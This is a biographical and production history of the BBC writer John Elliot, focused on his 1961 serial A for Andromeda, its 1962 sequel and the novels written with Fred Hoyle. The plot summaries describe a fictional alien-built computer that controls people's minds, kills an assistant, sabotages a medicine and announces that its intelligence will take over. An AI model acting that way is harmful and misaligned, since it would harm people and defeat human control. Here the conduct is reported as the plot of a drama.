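# John Elliot, the BBC writer and producer who wrote A for Andromeda with Fred Hoyle

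## Documentary films and early BBC drama, 1946–1960

John Elliot (1918–1997) was a British television writer, producer and director who spent most of his working life on the BBC's staff or writing for it. His best-known work is *A for Andromeda* (1961), a science-fiction serial written with the astronomer Fred Hoyle, in which scientists build a computer from instructions received from space. He also devised *Mogul*, a drama about an oil company, which the BBC renamed *The Troubleshooters* and broadcast until 1972. He came to science fiction late, having spent the fifteen years before 1961 making documentary films and then plays based on research.

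Elliot's surname ends in a single t. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Elliot, John* warns against confusing him with John Elliott, who wrote the political thriller *Dragon's Feast* (1970). The mistake is easy to make, as the publisher's author page, Hachette UK's *John Elliott*, uses both spellings.

Most of the dates and job titles in accounts of his career come from Elliot himself. On 27 July 1993 Alan Lawson recorded a ninety-minute interview with him for an archive of interviews with film and television workers. The archive's page, the British Entertainment History Project's *John Elliot*, has a summary of the conversation, a long dated list of works that looks like Elliot's own CV, and part of a letter. Lawson noted that Elliot had Parkinson's disease and at times had trouble remembering, but thought that the interview and the list together gave a reasonable account of his career.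 Elliot wrote to Lawson five days later, evidently after listening to the recording, and corrected four mistakes of fact. Only one affects his credits: he had called himself Head of the BBC's television Script Department in 1961–62, when he had been Assistant Head. Since he corrected a mistake that had overstated his rank, he probably did not inflate his other credits. However, he had also said that a colleague was dead who had only retired, and several dates in the list carry question marks.

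### Training in film

The war interrupted Elliot's studies at London University. After leaving the forces in 1946, he got a place with Greenpark Productions through a training scheme run by the film technicians' union, ACT. Greenpark made documentaries for sponsors, including the Central Office of Information (COI), the government's publicity department, and the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, later BP. Elliot directed *Village in the Wheatfield* (1948) for the COI, and the Edinburgh Film Festival selected it that year.

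Elliot joined BBC Television in 1949 to run "documentary and sequence" film production, and held the job until 1953. Most television then went out live from a studio, so "sequences" were presumably short filmed passages that a live programme could cut to.

*Henry Moore* (1951), a film about the sculptor, is the one from these years that still gets attention. Elliot lists it among "films produced", shared with "John Reed and Alan Lawson", and adds that it won an award at the Venice festival. The BFI, Britain's national film institute, credits John Read (the correct spelling) as director and describes the film as the first filmed portrait of a living British artist and a landmark in the BBC's use of film. Elliot ran the production side from which it came, and "produced" in his list can mean no more than that. The Lawson he credits is presumably the man who interviewed him four decades later.

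### *War in the Air*

*War in the Air* was a much larger project, with fifteen half-hour films on the history of air power, which the BBC showed weekly from November 1954 to February 1955.

According to a publicity text, TheTVDB's *War in the Air*, the work took two years and drew on nearly 12 million feet of Allied and enemy film. If that figure is right and the film was standard 35 mm, the seven and a half hours of television came from about 2,200 hours of footage.

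The first part, *The Fated Sky*, followed the development of aircraft up to the outbreak of war. The second, *Battle for Britain*, covered the bombing of Manchester, Liverpool, Coventry and other cities, and how their people kept getting to work on time. It ended with a count of a million houses lost and forty thousand citizens dead. Part fourteen covered post-war British aviation, the Berlin Airlift, Korea and NATO, according to *Episode no. 14 of Series “War in the Air”*, a record at the Australian Centre for the Moving Image.

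That late turn to the Cold War bears on who wanted the series made. The title of the historian S. P. MacKenzie's 2006 article on it in *Contemporary British History* mentions Churchill and the Air Ministry, the department in charge of the Royal Air Force. The title also presents the series as the BBC's response to *Victory at Sea*, the American network NBC's 26-part history of the naval war (1952–53). Both series combined wartime footage with music by a famous composer, Richard Rodgers for *Victory at Sea* and Arthur Bliss for *War in the Air*. The extent of the Air Ministry's involvement is less clear. An unsigned database entry, Cinemojo's *War in the Air*, lists the ministry, NATO and the COI as producing bodies alongside the BBC, but the Imperial War Museums' catalogue entry, IWM's *War in the Air No 2*, lists only the BBC Film Unit as production company. IWM does name Sir Philip Joubert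 de la Ferté, an RAF air chief marshal, among the people who made the film. He also wrote the foreword to the book of the series, as the library record Eton College's *War in the air* shows.

ACMI credits Elliot as producer of *War in the Air* and Philip Dorté as director, while IWM lists both men without distinguishing their roles. Elliot's claim to have produced the series is therefore well supported. His claim to have written it is plausible, but the only evidence for it is his own list.

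He called it the first BBC television film series. Marcus (2022), in *Rainbow City*, an article for the website Television Heaven, wrongly calls it the first documentary series the BBC ever made. King (1975), in *The Influence of Documentary Methods upon BBC Television Drama*, a doctoral thesis, includes a picture from *The Course of Justice*, a documentary series that was already running in December 1951. The BBC made that series in the studio with actors, and Elliot took up this kind of work next.

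### Writer-producers and the dramatised documentary

According to Marcus, the BBC seconded Elliot to the United Nations on the strength of *War in the Air*. He was film and television officer in New York in 1955–56, and his list includes one film from the posting, *Golden Gate*. On his return he joined the BBC Drama Department as a staff writer-producer, responsible for both writing programmes and getting them made. BBC producers of the period commonly directed as well, so one person could work on a programme from the first research trip to transmission.

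A dramatised documentary was a factually researched programme that actors performed from a script. King credits Robert Barr and Duncan Ross with developing the form in the 1940s, in a very small Documentary Group. They used actors largely because television cameras could not easily go into a magistrates' court or a probation office. The writer went instead, and the producer rebuilt the place in the studio. King explains that because the programmes were broadcast live, writers had to order their scenes so that the action continued without a break while actors and cameras moved between sets. It must have helped writers to know where the cameras would be.

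Contemporaries used the label "documentary" loosely. In *The Television Annual for 1958*, Baily captions *The Wharf Road Mob* as a BBC documentary, even though Anthony Newley played a Teddy boy in it.

The Documentary Group ended in 1955. By the late 1950s its kind of programme had become what King calls documentary-drama, "fiction based on fact", and belonged to the Drama Department. Elliot joined the department in 1956, during this change. Others invented the form, and unlike Barr and Ross, he came to it from film.

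### *A Man from the Sun*

Elliot travelled home from New York by way of the Bahamas, and he traced his first notable play to that stop. In an interview for a 1992 documentary, quoted by Marcus, he described a colonial way of life like something from an Edwardian storybook, and people with a "simple faith in England". Elliot thought the England they believed in was "old, tired, grey and corrupt". He was interested in the moment when West Indians who held that faith would meet what he called the "grotty real Britain". He spent the summer of 1956 researching in Brixton and other parts of London where West Indians had settled.

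*A Man from the Sun* was broadcast on 8 November 1956, only months after Elliot began his research, and ran for just under an hour. In it, a party of West Indian settlers arrives in London, meets prejudice from white Londoners and finds a place in the West Indian community already there. An unsigned film-database entry, *A Man from the Sun*, names Elliot as director and lists the cast. Errol John, an actor and playwright who had come from Trinidad in 1951, played Cleve Lawrence. Cy Grant, from Guyana, whom viewers came to know as the calypso singer on the BBC's *Tonight*, played Alvin Jarvis. Earl Cameron played Joseph Brent and Nadia Cattouse played Nina. A synopsis on the streaming service MUBI, *A Man from the Sun*, puts the number of recent West Indian settlers at 75,000 and describes the play as being about the gap between the mythical country and the real one, which is almost word for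 word Elliot's own description.

In the *Radio Times*, the BBC's listings magazine, Elliot told viewers that this was "not another programme about the colour-bar", meaning the practice of refusing Black people lodgings, jobs or service. He wrote that its subjects included prejudice, work and housing. The BBC had already broadcast *Has Britain a Colour Bar?* in 1955, which *Representing black Britain* (Malik, 1998) identifies as the first documentary to address race in Britain. Elliot moved the subject into drama, where the settlers could be characters with hopes and disappointments as well as evidence in an inquiry.

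In his *Radio Times* piece, Elliot was addressing people who already lived in Britain, since only they can be the "we" in the adjustments that "we and our new neighbours" would have to make. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Black and White in Colour*, an article on the 1992 documentary, places the play among the innovative dramas about Black British experience. It also reports the documentary's finding that most programmes before the 1970s spoke about Black people without addressing them. Elliot's preview suggests that his play was open to that objection, and he later came to a similar view himself. He shared the writing of *Rainbow City*, his 1967 series about a Jamaican solicitor, with the actor Horace James, and later said he had begun to feel that Black writers should be writing such scripts in place of "people like me".

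Elliot is again the source for the mood of 1956, speaking thirty-six years later. He remembered that race "wasn't a major issue then", except to people with extreme views on either side, and that the BBC worried less about controversy than it did later. This may be a fair memory of that autumn, since the Notting Hill riots, in which white crowds attacked West Indians in west London, were still two years away.

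*A Man from the Sun* gained most of its reputation later. BBC 2 repeated it in 1992 as part of a BFI season of archive programmes. According to Malik, little television from the period could be shown again because programmes went out live, the BBC recorded few of them, and hardly anyone thought they were worth keeping. The play's survival is probably part of why it stands out so far above the rest of Elliot's work from the 1950s. *Ten breakthrough Black moments in British TV* (2022), by the broadcasting regulator Ofcom, lists it first and says it is "said to be" the earliest programme to portray how Black people in Britain lived. Given the 1955 documentary, the claim is safer if limited to drama.

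### *The Golden Egg* and the 1959 award

Elliot is credited with about one or two new pieces a year for the rest of the decade. *The Bloodless Arena* followed in 1957, *Christmas at Home* in 1958, and *Roundabout* and *High Fidelity* in 1959. *The Golden Egg* (1958), a dramatised documentary about big business, matters most for what came later because it was an early attempt at the world of *Mogul*.

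In December 1959 the Guild of Television Producers and Directors announced a special award shared by Elliot and John Freeman, the interviewer on the BBC's *Face to Face*. Hachette UK also mentions the prize. It was probably for Elliot's work in general, since it was a special award and he had no single outstanding success that year. In Elliot's list, the note about the award directly follows *Death in Mind*, a script for the detective series *Maigret*, but the award cannot have been for that script because the BBC did not show it until 1962.

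His last pieces before the move to the Script Department were *Never Die*, with Geoffrey Bush, and *Who Pays the Piper?*, both from 1960.

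## A for Andromeda, 1961: how it was made and what Elliot wrote

Fred Hoyle (1915–2001) was a Cambridge astronomer who helped work out how stars make the chemical elements. He also coined the name "Big Bang" for a theory he rejected. His 1950 radio lectures earned him the nickname "radio cosmologist", according to MacTutor's *Fred Hoyle*, and by 1960 he had published two science-fiction novels, *The Black Cloud* and *Ossian's Ride*.

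The BBC had broadcast a radio version of *The Black Cloud* in 1957 and was interested in a television one, but Hoyle had already signed away the film rights. Norman James, a BBC designer who hoped to become a producer, then asked Hoyle about the rights to *Ossian's Ride*. When James learned that Hoyle was interested in writing a new story for television, he told Elliot, who wanted to make a science-fiction serial.

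The usual account describes Elliot as assistant head of the Script Department at this point. His own list of posts dates that job to 1961–62 and shows him as a writer-producer in the Drama Department in June 1960, by which time the talks with Hoyle were under way. Either his list is off by a year or the usual account dates the job too early.

Elliot, James and a BBC script editor, Donald Bull, went to hear Hoyle's story. We Are Cult's *Sixty Years Of ‘A for Andromeda’* places the meeting in a Cambridge pub, where Hoyle talked them through the plot for a couple of hours. According to a *Radio Times* preview, reprinted in Sixties City's *A for Andromeda*, Hoyle dictated the story to a tape recorder. Both accounts may be true, since he could have talked first and dictated later. Hoyle outlined enough for eight episodes. His starting point was Project Ozma, in which the American astronomer Frank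 Drake had just begun listening for radio signals from other civilisations.

In late June 1960 the BBC offered Hoyle 250 guineas (£262.50) for the idea, which Elliot would dramatise in seven half-hour parts. Hoyle called this "unsatisfactorily low". He calculated a fee of 1,000 guineas (£1,050), which he put at only 2 to 3 per cent of what the BBC would receive from licences. By that estimate, the serial's share of the licence money was between £35,000 and £52,500. He added that American rates were considerably higher. Hoyle and the BBC settled on 700 guineas (£735).

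### From half-hours to 45 minutes

Elliot delivered his drafts in March and April 1961. The BBC then decided that each episode should run for 45 minutes, so he had to stretch 210 minutes of story to 315, with filming due to start in July. When he turned the serial into a novel that summer, he went back to something close to the shorter scripts and dropped much of the padding.

He also made a large change to Hoyle's story by making Andromeda, the being that the computer creates, a young woman. Hoyle had imagined the character as androgynous. In the finished serial, Andromeda is a living copy of a woman the machine has killed. An androgynous being could hardly have been that copy, so Elliot probably added the link between the two characters as well.

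In a second, late change, the biologist George Dawnay became Madeleine Dawnay, played by Mary Morris. It is harder to tell who made this change. Hoyle and the director, Michael Hayes, both expected women to hold more such jobs by 1970. The rewriting was evidently quick, because Hayes had to warn Morris that her character "appears to smoke a pipe half way through".

James had wanted to produce the serial himself, but the BBC thought it too complicated for a beginner. It made him designer and co-producer with Hayes, who had directed the Shakespeare serial *An Age of Kings* (1960), and paid him extra for helping to develop the idea. The crew filmed at IBM's offices in London and at an army base at Manorbier in Wales, which stood in for a Scottish rocket station. The army also lent a helicopter and a motor launch. The studio work took seven weeks, at an episode a week, and finished on 13 September.

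The mock interviews that open each episode were an afterthought, shot on 22 September, less than two weeks before the first broadcast. In them, the senior scientist, Professor Reinhart, looks back on the disaster. They copied the style of *Face to Face*, the programme of John Freeman, who had shared Elliot's 1959 award. Kenneth Kendall, a real BBC newsreader, played the interviewer in the first episode. We Are Cult compares the whole serial to a dramatised documentary, the kind of programme Elliot had been making, but nobody seems to have recorded whether the interviews were his idea.

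### The plot

The story is set from 1970 to 1972, which was then the near future. Just before a giant radio telescope opens in the north of England, Reinhart's staff pick up a repeating signal from the direction of Andromeda. Accounts differ on how far it has travelled. According to SF Encyclopedia's entry *A for Andromeda*, the source is the Andromeda Galaxy, more than two million light years away. According to Sixties City, the signal has travelled for two hundred years, which would put the senders within our own galaxy, in the constellation Andromeda.

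John Fleming, a brilliant and bad-tempered young scientist, realises that the signal is a computer program. He uses a computer in London, with help from an assistant called Christine, and finds that the message contains the design for a far more advanced computer, a program for it to run, and data for the program. He calls it "a do-it-yourself kit" and adds that "it isn't human".

Fleming presses the government to build the machine, and it does so in secret at Thorness, a military rocket base on the Scottish coast. His colleague Dennis Bridger sells information about the project to Intel, an international business cartel (the chip maker Intel was founded later, in 1968). Judy Adamson, a security agent, discovers this, and Bridger falls from a cliff while running from her.

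Once running, the computer displays formulae that its users can recognise, and learns from their answers what kind of intelligence it is dealing with. Then it gives instructions for making living cells. Dawnay follows them and produces a simple organism, which grows into a blob with a single large eye. The staff name it Cyclops. Fleming now suspects that the computer has purposes of its own, and discovers that two exposed terminals beside its display can affect the minds of people who stand near them.

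Fleming is partly responsible for the danger he warns about, though many summaries present him only as the man whose warnings everyone ignores. He had wanted the machine built. In the *Radio Times* billing for the fifth episode, quoted in BFI's *The Murderer*, he also suggests a direct electrical link between Cyclops and the computer, "against his better judgment". The link gives the computer a poor view of human beings, and it wants a better one. It compels Christine to take hold of the terminals, and the shock kills her.

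The computer has learned enough from Christine to issue new instructions, this time for a human embryo. Fleming demands that his colleagues destroy the embryo, but they refuse. It grows unnaturally fast into a double of Christine, whom they call Andromeda. She learns to speak, and they bring her to the computer, which can now act through a person who can move around and talk to ministers. The computer then kills Cyclops because it no longer needs the creature.

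From here the computer gains influence by being useful. In the sixth episode a foreign power fires missiles over Britain to show that nobody can stop them. Headhunter's Holosuite Wiki's *A for Andromeda*, a fan site's guide to the episode, quotes the American general, Vandenberg, as saying that "somebody in the East" wants to show off its technical edge. Andromeda works out how to intercept the missiles, and the British bring one down. The government now wants her for industry as well as defence. She develops an enzyme that heals injured cells, and ministers agree a trade deal for it with Intel, the same cartel that had been buying Bridger's secrets. Fleming keeps objecting, so they bar him from the computer.

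Dawnay, who now shares Fleming's doubts, helps him by entering a program meant to convince the computer that Andromeda is dead. Andromeda finds the program and reverses it. The computer retaliates by corrupting the enzyme formula. This makes Dawnay and her assistants gravely ill, and Fleming has to work out the correct formula to save them.

By the last episode Fleming, Dawnay, Reinhart and Judy all agree that Andromeda must be stopped, but the military now controls the project. Andromeda has told the scientists, "Our intelligence is going to take over and yours is going to die." She tries to kill Fleming and fails, then admits that she is the computer's slave. Fleming gets into the computer room and wrecks the machine with an axe. Andromeda can now act for herself, and she burns the copies of the original message so that nobody can build another machine. She and Fleming escape to an island,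 where she falls into a deep pool in a cave and seems to drown. Soldiers take Fleming back to Thorness.

The first serial leaves the senders' motive fairly unclear. Marcus (2018), in *A for Andromeda*, describes a benevolent plan to use a certain amount of tyranny to save other races from destroying themselves, but that explanation seems to belong to the sequel.

### Who wrote what

In May 1961, while the serial was still in preparation, Souvenir Press wrote to the BBC about publishing a novel based on it. Elliot replied that the concept was Hoyle's but the characterisation, dialogue and plot structure were his own. Andrew Pixley's notes for the 2006 DVD set report the exchange. Elliot had finished his drafts only weeks before, so fading memory cannot have affected his claim the way it might have in 1993. But he did have something to gain, since he was in effect telling a publisher who should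 write the book, and in July Souvenir commissioned him to write it.

Other evidence from the time supports him. The BBC had offered to pay Hoyle for an idea and named Elliot as the dramatist. The *Radio Times*, which had good reason to emphasise Hoyle's part, said that he had dictated the story and Elliot had dramatised it. Forster (1961), the *Spectator*'s critic, made the same distinction in *Fair Coz* when he criticised the second episode. He supposed that Hoyle's idea had "seemed promising enough in outline", but complained that Elliot's dramatisation had "tied lead weights to its imaginative wings".

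"Plot structure" is the weakest of Elliot's three claims. Hoyle had given the BBC men a plot with enough material for eight episodes, and nobody can now say how closely the scripts follow it without Hoyle's tape or a full outline to compare them with. Elliot may have meant only the division into episodes and the order of scenes, or he may have meant a good deal more, since turning Andromeda into a copy of Christine must have led to other changes in the plot.

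The formal credit doesn't show any of this. The BFI's catalogue record for the first episode, *The Message*, lists Hoyle and Elliot together under "script", with Hoyle first, as the *Radio Times* did. At least one reviewer accepted this billing. *The Times* wrote after the first episode that "the skill of Mr Hoyle the novelist" would mainly have to hold the audience. The SF Encyclopedia's wording, that Elliot wrote the serial "from a storyline by Fred Hoyle", fits the evidence better. Elliot himself claimed less in later life than he had in 1961. His list of works has only "serial, with Fred Hoyle".

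No statement by Elliot about computers, or about the serial as a warning, has come to light. The summary of his 1993 interview mentions the Andromeda serials only as work done with Hoyle, though the recording itself may contain more. The blog Oikofuge, which compares the novels with Hoyle's solo fiction, says Elliot was plainly "not entirely on board" with Hoyle's idea that scientists should run the world, but this is a guess based on the sequel's plot. Fleming's speeches are no better evidence of Elliot's beliefs. Elliot wrote the words, but the danger they describe may well have been part of the concept he credited to Hoyle.

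### Michael Hayes and Julie Christie

Elliot's publisher has since credited him with too much. Hachette UK has him directing both Andromeda serials and "discovering Julie Christie in the process".

Hayes directed the first serial. The BFI's record names no separate director, but lists him and James as producers, a job that often included directing. The fan guide to the sixth episode names Hayes as director. Elliot's list also supports this, since it places the serial under "writing" but notes that he "produced and directed" *Rainbow City* as well.

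Hayes also found Christie. The production team wanted an unknown young actress, and an agent recommended her, then a student at the Central School of Speech and Drama, as "the new Bardot". This account comes from a documentary made for the 2006 DVD, forty-five years later, and the line about Bardot sounds embellished. But Marcus also says Hayes discovered her at a drama school, and nothing on the publisher's page contradicts this.

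Christie wanted to show more of Andromeda's feelings, but Hayes told her to stay impassive and rely on the camera. He also advised the BBC to sign her for a sequel before she became a star, but the BBC ignored the advice. Elliot's contribution to her success was writing Andromeda as a young woman.

### Audiences and critics

The BBC showed the serial on Tuesday evenings at half past eight, from 3 October to 14 November 1961. The first episode had 7.5 million viewers, and the audience had reached 12.9 million by the end. The average over the seven weeks was 9.6 million. If the last episode had 12.9 million viewers, the five in between averaged about 9.4 million, which means much of the growth must have come late.

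The reviews were mixed, and most of the surviving quotations from them deal with the opening. *The Times* thought the serial had started well. The London *Evening News* called it "a jolly good successor to Quatermass", the BBC's 1950s serials about a rocket scientist, which had set the standard for science fiction on British television. L. Marsland Gander of the *Daily Telegraph*, who knew Hoyle's books, felt impatient. The *Sunday Times* found nothing exciting in it, and Philip Phillips of the *Daily Herald* said he would not watch the next six episodes, though he conceded they might be brilliant.

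Forster made the most detailed complaint. He found the production "desperately slow" and argued that the stranger a story is, the more matter-of-fact its details have to be. His example was a scene in the second episode in which someone shoots at Judy, the security officer, at a lonely research station. She doesn't tell any guards or search for the gunman, and drifts into a love scene with a scientist. The criticism was awkward for Elliot, whose reputation rested on getting the facts of ordinary life right.

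The BBC commissioned audience research reports on the first, fifth and seventh episodes. At first, many respondents thought the serial slow and too full of scientific terms. The late decision to lengthen every episode by half may explain some of the slowness. Opinion improved as the serial went on. After the fifth episode one viewer wrote that the serial, "like Andromeda herself, suddenly came alive". Another objected that the way the scientists had created her was contrary to Christian belief.

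DNA, which the characters kept mentioning, seems to have been new to some viewers, as one reader wrote to the *Radio Times* to explain that it really existed. A correspondent to the BBC's *Points of View* was tired of Fleming's "overacted hysterical outbursts". Fred Taylor, who went on to a career in science, liked Fleming at once. In *A glimpse of my own future, and a girl to boot*, he recalls wanting to be like him and to explore the universe with "as much high technology as possible". This was an odd lesson to draw from a serial whose hero ends by taking an axe to the most advanced machine on Earth, but it was probably common among teenagers who watched.

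MGM, Hammer and the Associated British Picture Corporation asked about the film rights, but no film followed. The Italian broadcaster RAI made a five-part version in the early 1970s, and the BBC remade the story as a ninety-minute drama in 2006.

### What survives

The BBC wiped the serial, as it did most of its programmes from the period. For decades only fragments remained, including part of the last episode. In 2005 a private collector gave the BBC a film print of the sixth episode, *The Face of the Tiger*, complete except for Reinhart's opening interview. Marcus's figure of about eleven surviving minutes, published in 2018, was therefore already out of date. Clips from the first three episodes also survive. A sound recording of the whole seventh episode, made at home from the broadcast, reached the BBC late in 2006.

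Hayes had kept tele-snaps (photographs taken from a television screen during transmission) of all seven episodes. The 2006 DVD set uses them with captions to tell the missing parts of the story. It also includes the scripts as computer files, according to DVDCompare. Elliot's work on the serial has therefore survived better than that of Hayes and the cast, since anyone with the discs can still read his scripts for the missing episodes.

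## The Andromeda Breakthrough and the two novels, 1961–1964

The BBC was thinking about a sequel before it knew how many people would watch the first serial. Souvenir Press's contract for the novel, drawn up in the summer of 1961, gave the publisher first claim on a novel of the next story. According to Sixties City's *The Andromeda Breakthrough*, the large audience at the end of the first serial let the BBC commission the sequel immediately, so the ratings probably led the BBC to go ahead with a plan it already had.

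*The Andromeda Breakthrough* ran for six weekly episodes, from 28 June to 2 August 1962. Elliot had much more control over it than over *A for Andromeda*. He wrote it with Hoyle, produced it, and directed the first, third and fifth episodes, while John Knight directed the other three. Sixties City names only Knight as director. Hachette UK says Elliot directed both serials, but he directed only half of this one. The directing job may have been open because Michael Hayes had gone to work in Irish television. We Are Cult notes that the BBC's former head of drama had recruited him there.

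Peter Halliday, Mary Morris and John Hollis returned as Fleming, Dawnay and the Intel agent Kaufman, but Susan Hampshire replaced Julie Christie. According to Marcus in Television Heaven's *The Andromeda Breakthrough*, the BBC had declined to pay £300 for an option to keep Christie, less than half of what it had paid Hoyle for the first story, and she then committed to a film. *With John Elliot*, a page on a website about Hoyle, mentions only the film work.

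Hoyle had thought Christie ideal and later described the production as something of a near disaster. He also disliked the amount of politics in the story. Marcus attributes the politics to Elliot's influence. If Marcus is right, Hoyle's dislike is evidence of who contributed what, because he is unlikely to have resented his own idea.

### The second computer

Andromeda has survived her fall into the pool, and she and Fleming hide from the authorities. In the novel, fog stops the army from searching for them, and the officers pass the time with tea and rum. Muddled Ramblings' *Andromeda Breakthrough* (2011) describes this with exasperation.

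The government finds the pair but has little use for them now that the computer and its plans are gone. It holds them in former army quarters until Kaufman kidnaps them for Intel and takes them to Azaran, a small, newly independent oil state in the Middle East. There they learn that burning the plans achieved less than Andromeda had hoped. According to The Silver Scream, a website that recaps the episodes, Intel had already obtained the code through Bridger and used it to build a second computer. Dawnay is also working in Azaran.

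Once the computer is running, it gains a hold over Mademoiselle Gamboule, who heads Intel's operation, much as the first computer did over Christine. Intel backs a military coup. Andromeda, whose body is failing because of a genetic flaw, is determined to find out what the message was for while she still can.

Meanwhile the weather gets worse. Storms spread around the world and the air becomes thinner. The cause is an organism that Dawnay made in an experiment at Thorness, using the first computer's instructions. In the novel, the scientists poured the samples down the drain. Accounts differ on what escaped. SF Encyclopedia's *The Andromeda Breakthrough* describes bacteria in the oceans, while TMDB's *Season 1 (1962)*, an episode guide, gives the cause as an "alien enzyme". Bacteria make more sense, since an enzyme cannot reproduce and could hardly spread through the oceans from one drain.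 Accounts also differ on what happens to the air. Marcus describes falling nitrogen, but in the publisher's blurb for the novel, which Risingshadow reproduces, people are dying from lack of oxygen.

Intel orders the scientists to find a remedy, which it means to sell on its own terms. In the novel, Dawnay synthesises a second bacterium that destroys the first. Kaufman takes charge after locking Gamboule out of the palace during a hurricane, which kills her. He plans to send samples to Britain for manufacture, so that Britain will be in Intel's debt. Dawnay goes to Azaran's president and tells him to announce at the United Nations that the remedy is a gift from his country. A counter-revolution removes Kaufman, and the remedy goes out to the world. Fleming and Dawnay then look for a way to save Andromeda.

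### Two endings

Andromeda finally works out why the senders transmitted the message. Civilisations around yellow stars, such as the Sun, tend to destroy themselves, with nuclear weapons or otherwise. The senders try to prevent this by giving them what SF Encyclopedia calls "salutary shocks". This is the benevolent tyranny that Marcus attributed to the first serial. The title of the last episode, *The Roman Peace*, fits this idea, since Rome kept the peace by conquest.

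Fleming also finds a way to bring the computer under human control. Summaries of the serial are vague about how, and even The Silver Scream's reviewer still had questions at the end. Fleming may be building on his idea in the second episode that a special program could convince the computer that he and Dawnay are on its side. Dawnay's similar trick in the first serial failed because Andromeda discovered it. In the sequel, Andromeda is trying to understand the message herself, so Fleming has a better chance.

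The sequel shows that Fleming solved very little by taking an axe to the computer, which the first serial had treated as the answer. Intel could build another computer, and the organism was already in the sea. The sequel also moves much of the blame from the machine to people, who carry out the coup, leave Gamboule to die and try to profit from a shortage of air. Human control of the computer is little comfort if the humans are Kaufman and his employers, so the last episode spends much of its time on who will own the remedy.

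SF Encyclopedia calls the senders' new motive implausible, and Oikofuge calls it a contrived twist meant to deliver a moral about science and scientists. The criticism is fair, because a speech in the last episode is not enough to explain the first computer's actions as stern kindness. It killed Christine and tried to have Fleming killed, and its spokeswoman announced that human intelligence was going to die.

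The sequel also drew smaller audiences than the first serial. Marcus thinks the threat to the atmosphere is its best idea and that some of the intrigue around Intel is padding. The Silver Scream's reviewer was kinder, and thought stock footage of a hurricane and war strengthened a cheap production. Elliot had plenty of practice with such footage from *War in the Air*.

### Fleming's argument with Dawnay

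In the second episode, Fleming discovers that Dawnay is working for Intel. She tells him that Azaran is poor and needs help with its agriculture, and she doesn't seem worried about the new computer. Fleming argues that the computer is evil and that whoever devised the code wants to dominate the world.

Dawnay is arguing about what people can do with the computer, and Fleming about what its designers want. Better crops would not prove Fleming wrong, because a hostile machine might well offer them. The first computer had made itself indispensable with missiles and medicine. But Fleming has no other plan for Azaran's farms, so he gives Dawnay little reason to leave.

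Fleming and Dawnay had already clashed in the first serial when, according to TheTVDB's guide, he wanted to close the project after the computer began to spell out the structure of a living cell. She later took his side, and the computer's revenge nearly killed her, which makes her calm in Azaran difficult to believe. Fleming then turns out to be right that following the computer's instructions is dangerous, since Dawnay's own experiment is wrecking the atmosphere, but largely wrong about the senders' motives.

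The first novel describes the computer Fleming fears in some technical detail. *The Computer*, a web page of annotated quotations from the book, includes a conversation in which he describes the machine's memory to Judy Adamson. It has six cores, each a cube three metres across with several million million elements, and he accepts her comparison of an element to a brain cell. When she remarks that it is bigger than a human brain, he replies, "Much bigger. And faster. And more efficient." The annotator estimates that there are about 40 million million elements in total, far more than the number of neurons in a brain. The total is much closer to the number of connections between neurons, since each neuron has thousands.

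*Static Connection*, Nicoll's (2018) review of the first novel, describes how Andromeda, later in the argument, openly tells Fleming that the computer plans to replace humanity. She can see no flaw in its reasoning, and Fleming kisses her instead of trying to find one. The serial also has a kiss, which We Are Cult describes as forced on her to teach her "the difference between nice and nasty", so Elliot seems to have kept close to his scripts on this point.

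The narrator's voice is new, though. In a scene that Oikofuge quotes, a minister doubts that strangers in space would send Britain the design for a kind of machine it already has. He picks his words "as though they were chocolates out of an assorted box", a joke that an actor could not convey just by speaking slowly.

### Writing the first novel

After Souvenir Press enquired in May 1961, Elliot sent the publisher his shooting scripts, and it commissioned the book from him in July. He wrote the novel in less than three months, while the serial was in production, and delivered the manuscript on 28 September, five days before the first episode was broadcast.

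Elliot could go back to his half-hour scripts for the book because a novel had no time slot to fill. The publisher already had this faster version when viewers and the *Spectator*'s critic complained that autumn about the serial's slow pace. The early scripts also lacked the mock interviews with Reinhart, which the crew shot only six days before Elliot handed in the book.

Vineyard (2022), by contrast, thinks in *A for Andromeda and Andromeda Breakthrough* that the novels expand on the serials. This need not contradict Pixley's DVD notes, since Elliot could have cut scenes and still added description and his characters' thoughts. But Vineyard could compare the first novel only with a reconstruction of a mostly lost serial, and Pixley's account is the better guide to what Elliot cut.

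Souvenir published *A for Andromeda: A Novel of Tomorrow* in February 1962 and promised it would "out-Quatermass Quatermass". The *Weekly Science Diary* found it exciting and praised its scientific accuracy. In April the Melbourne *Herald* ran it in twelve parts. Harper & Row published it in the United States in July and reprinted it in September, and the Science Fiction Book Club chose it that autumn. Nicoll read it more than fifty years later and thought it had aged surprisingly well, perhaps especially in its female characters.

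### Hoyle's condition

Souvenir's claim on the sequel worried Hoyle. He agreed to it only if Elliot wrote most of any second novel. His reasons are not known, but he had his own career as a novelist and probably did not want to owe Souvenir a book.

The condition makes it hard to read the cover credit, "Fred Hoyle and John Elliot", as a description of who wrote the prose. The commission for the first novel went to Elliot. For the second, the evidence is Hoyle's own demand, made before either book existed. That demand does not prove that Elliot later did the work, but the style of the books also suggests that he did. Oikofuge, whose author has also reviewed several of Hoyle's solo novels, finds the narrative voice in these two quite different and a little more evocative. Vineyard reports general agreement that Elliot did most of the writing and that Hoyle was largely a technical adviser, though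 this description understates Hoyle's role because he supplied the original story.

Hoyle and Elliot shared the copyright, as Author Wars' *The Andromeda Anthology* records. Hoyle's name came first on the covers, and Oikofuge is surely right that the reason was commercial.

### The sequel novel and later versions

The second novel, *The Andromeda Breakthrough: A Novel of Tomorrow's Universe*, came out in 1964, two years after its serial. Author Wars' *Andromeda Breakthrough* dates the American edition to January 1965.

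The second novel's chapters have titles such as "Outlook Unsettled", "Depression" and "Vortex", in keeping with the serial's "Cold Front" and "Gale Warning". The weather already worsens along with the plot in the first novel, and Oikofuge wonders whether Elliot had the sequel in mind when he wrote it. He could have, since according to *With John Elliot*, work on the follow-up began before the first serial went into production, and Elliot was writing the first novel during that production. But he may
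 have used bad weather simply because it is an obvious way to set a mood in Scotland.

In *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* in May 1965, the critic Judith Merril complained of "routine writing" and spy-story clichés in the second novel, but found the scientists "anything but stereotyped" and the central puzzle intriguing. Muddled Ramblings is harsher about the prose, which jumps between characters' thoughts within a scene and tells readers what to conclude about people without showing them why. If Elliot wrote most of the book, these complaints are about his work. One might expect such faults from a television writer, who could normally rely on actors to show what a character was like.

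Elliot also rewrote the first novel in simpler English for language students, and Macmillan published that version in 1964. By then he had written the story as half-hour scripts, longer scripts and two books. A children's version followed in 1969. In October 2020 Gollancz reissued both novels in one volume as *The Andromeda Anthology*, with an introduction by the critic and novelist Kim Newman.

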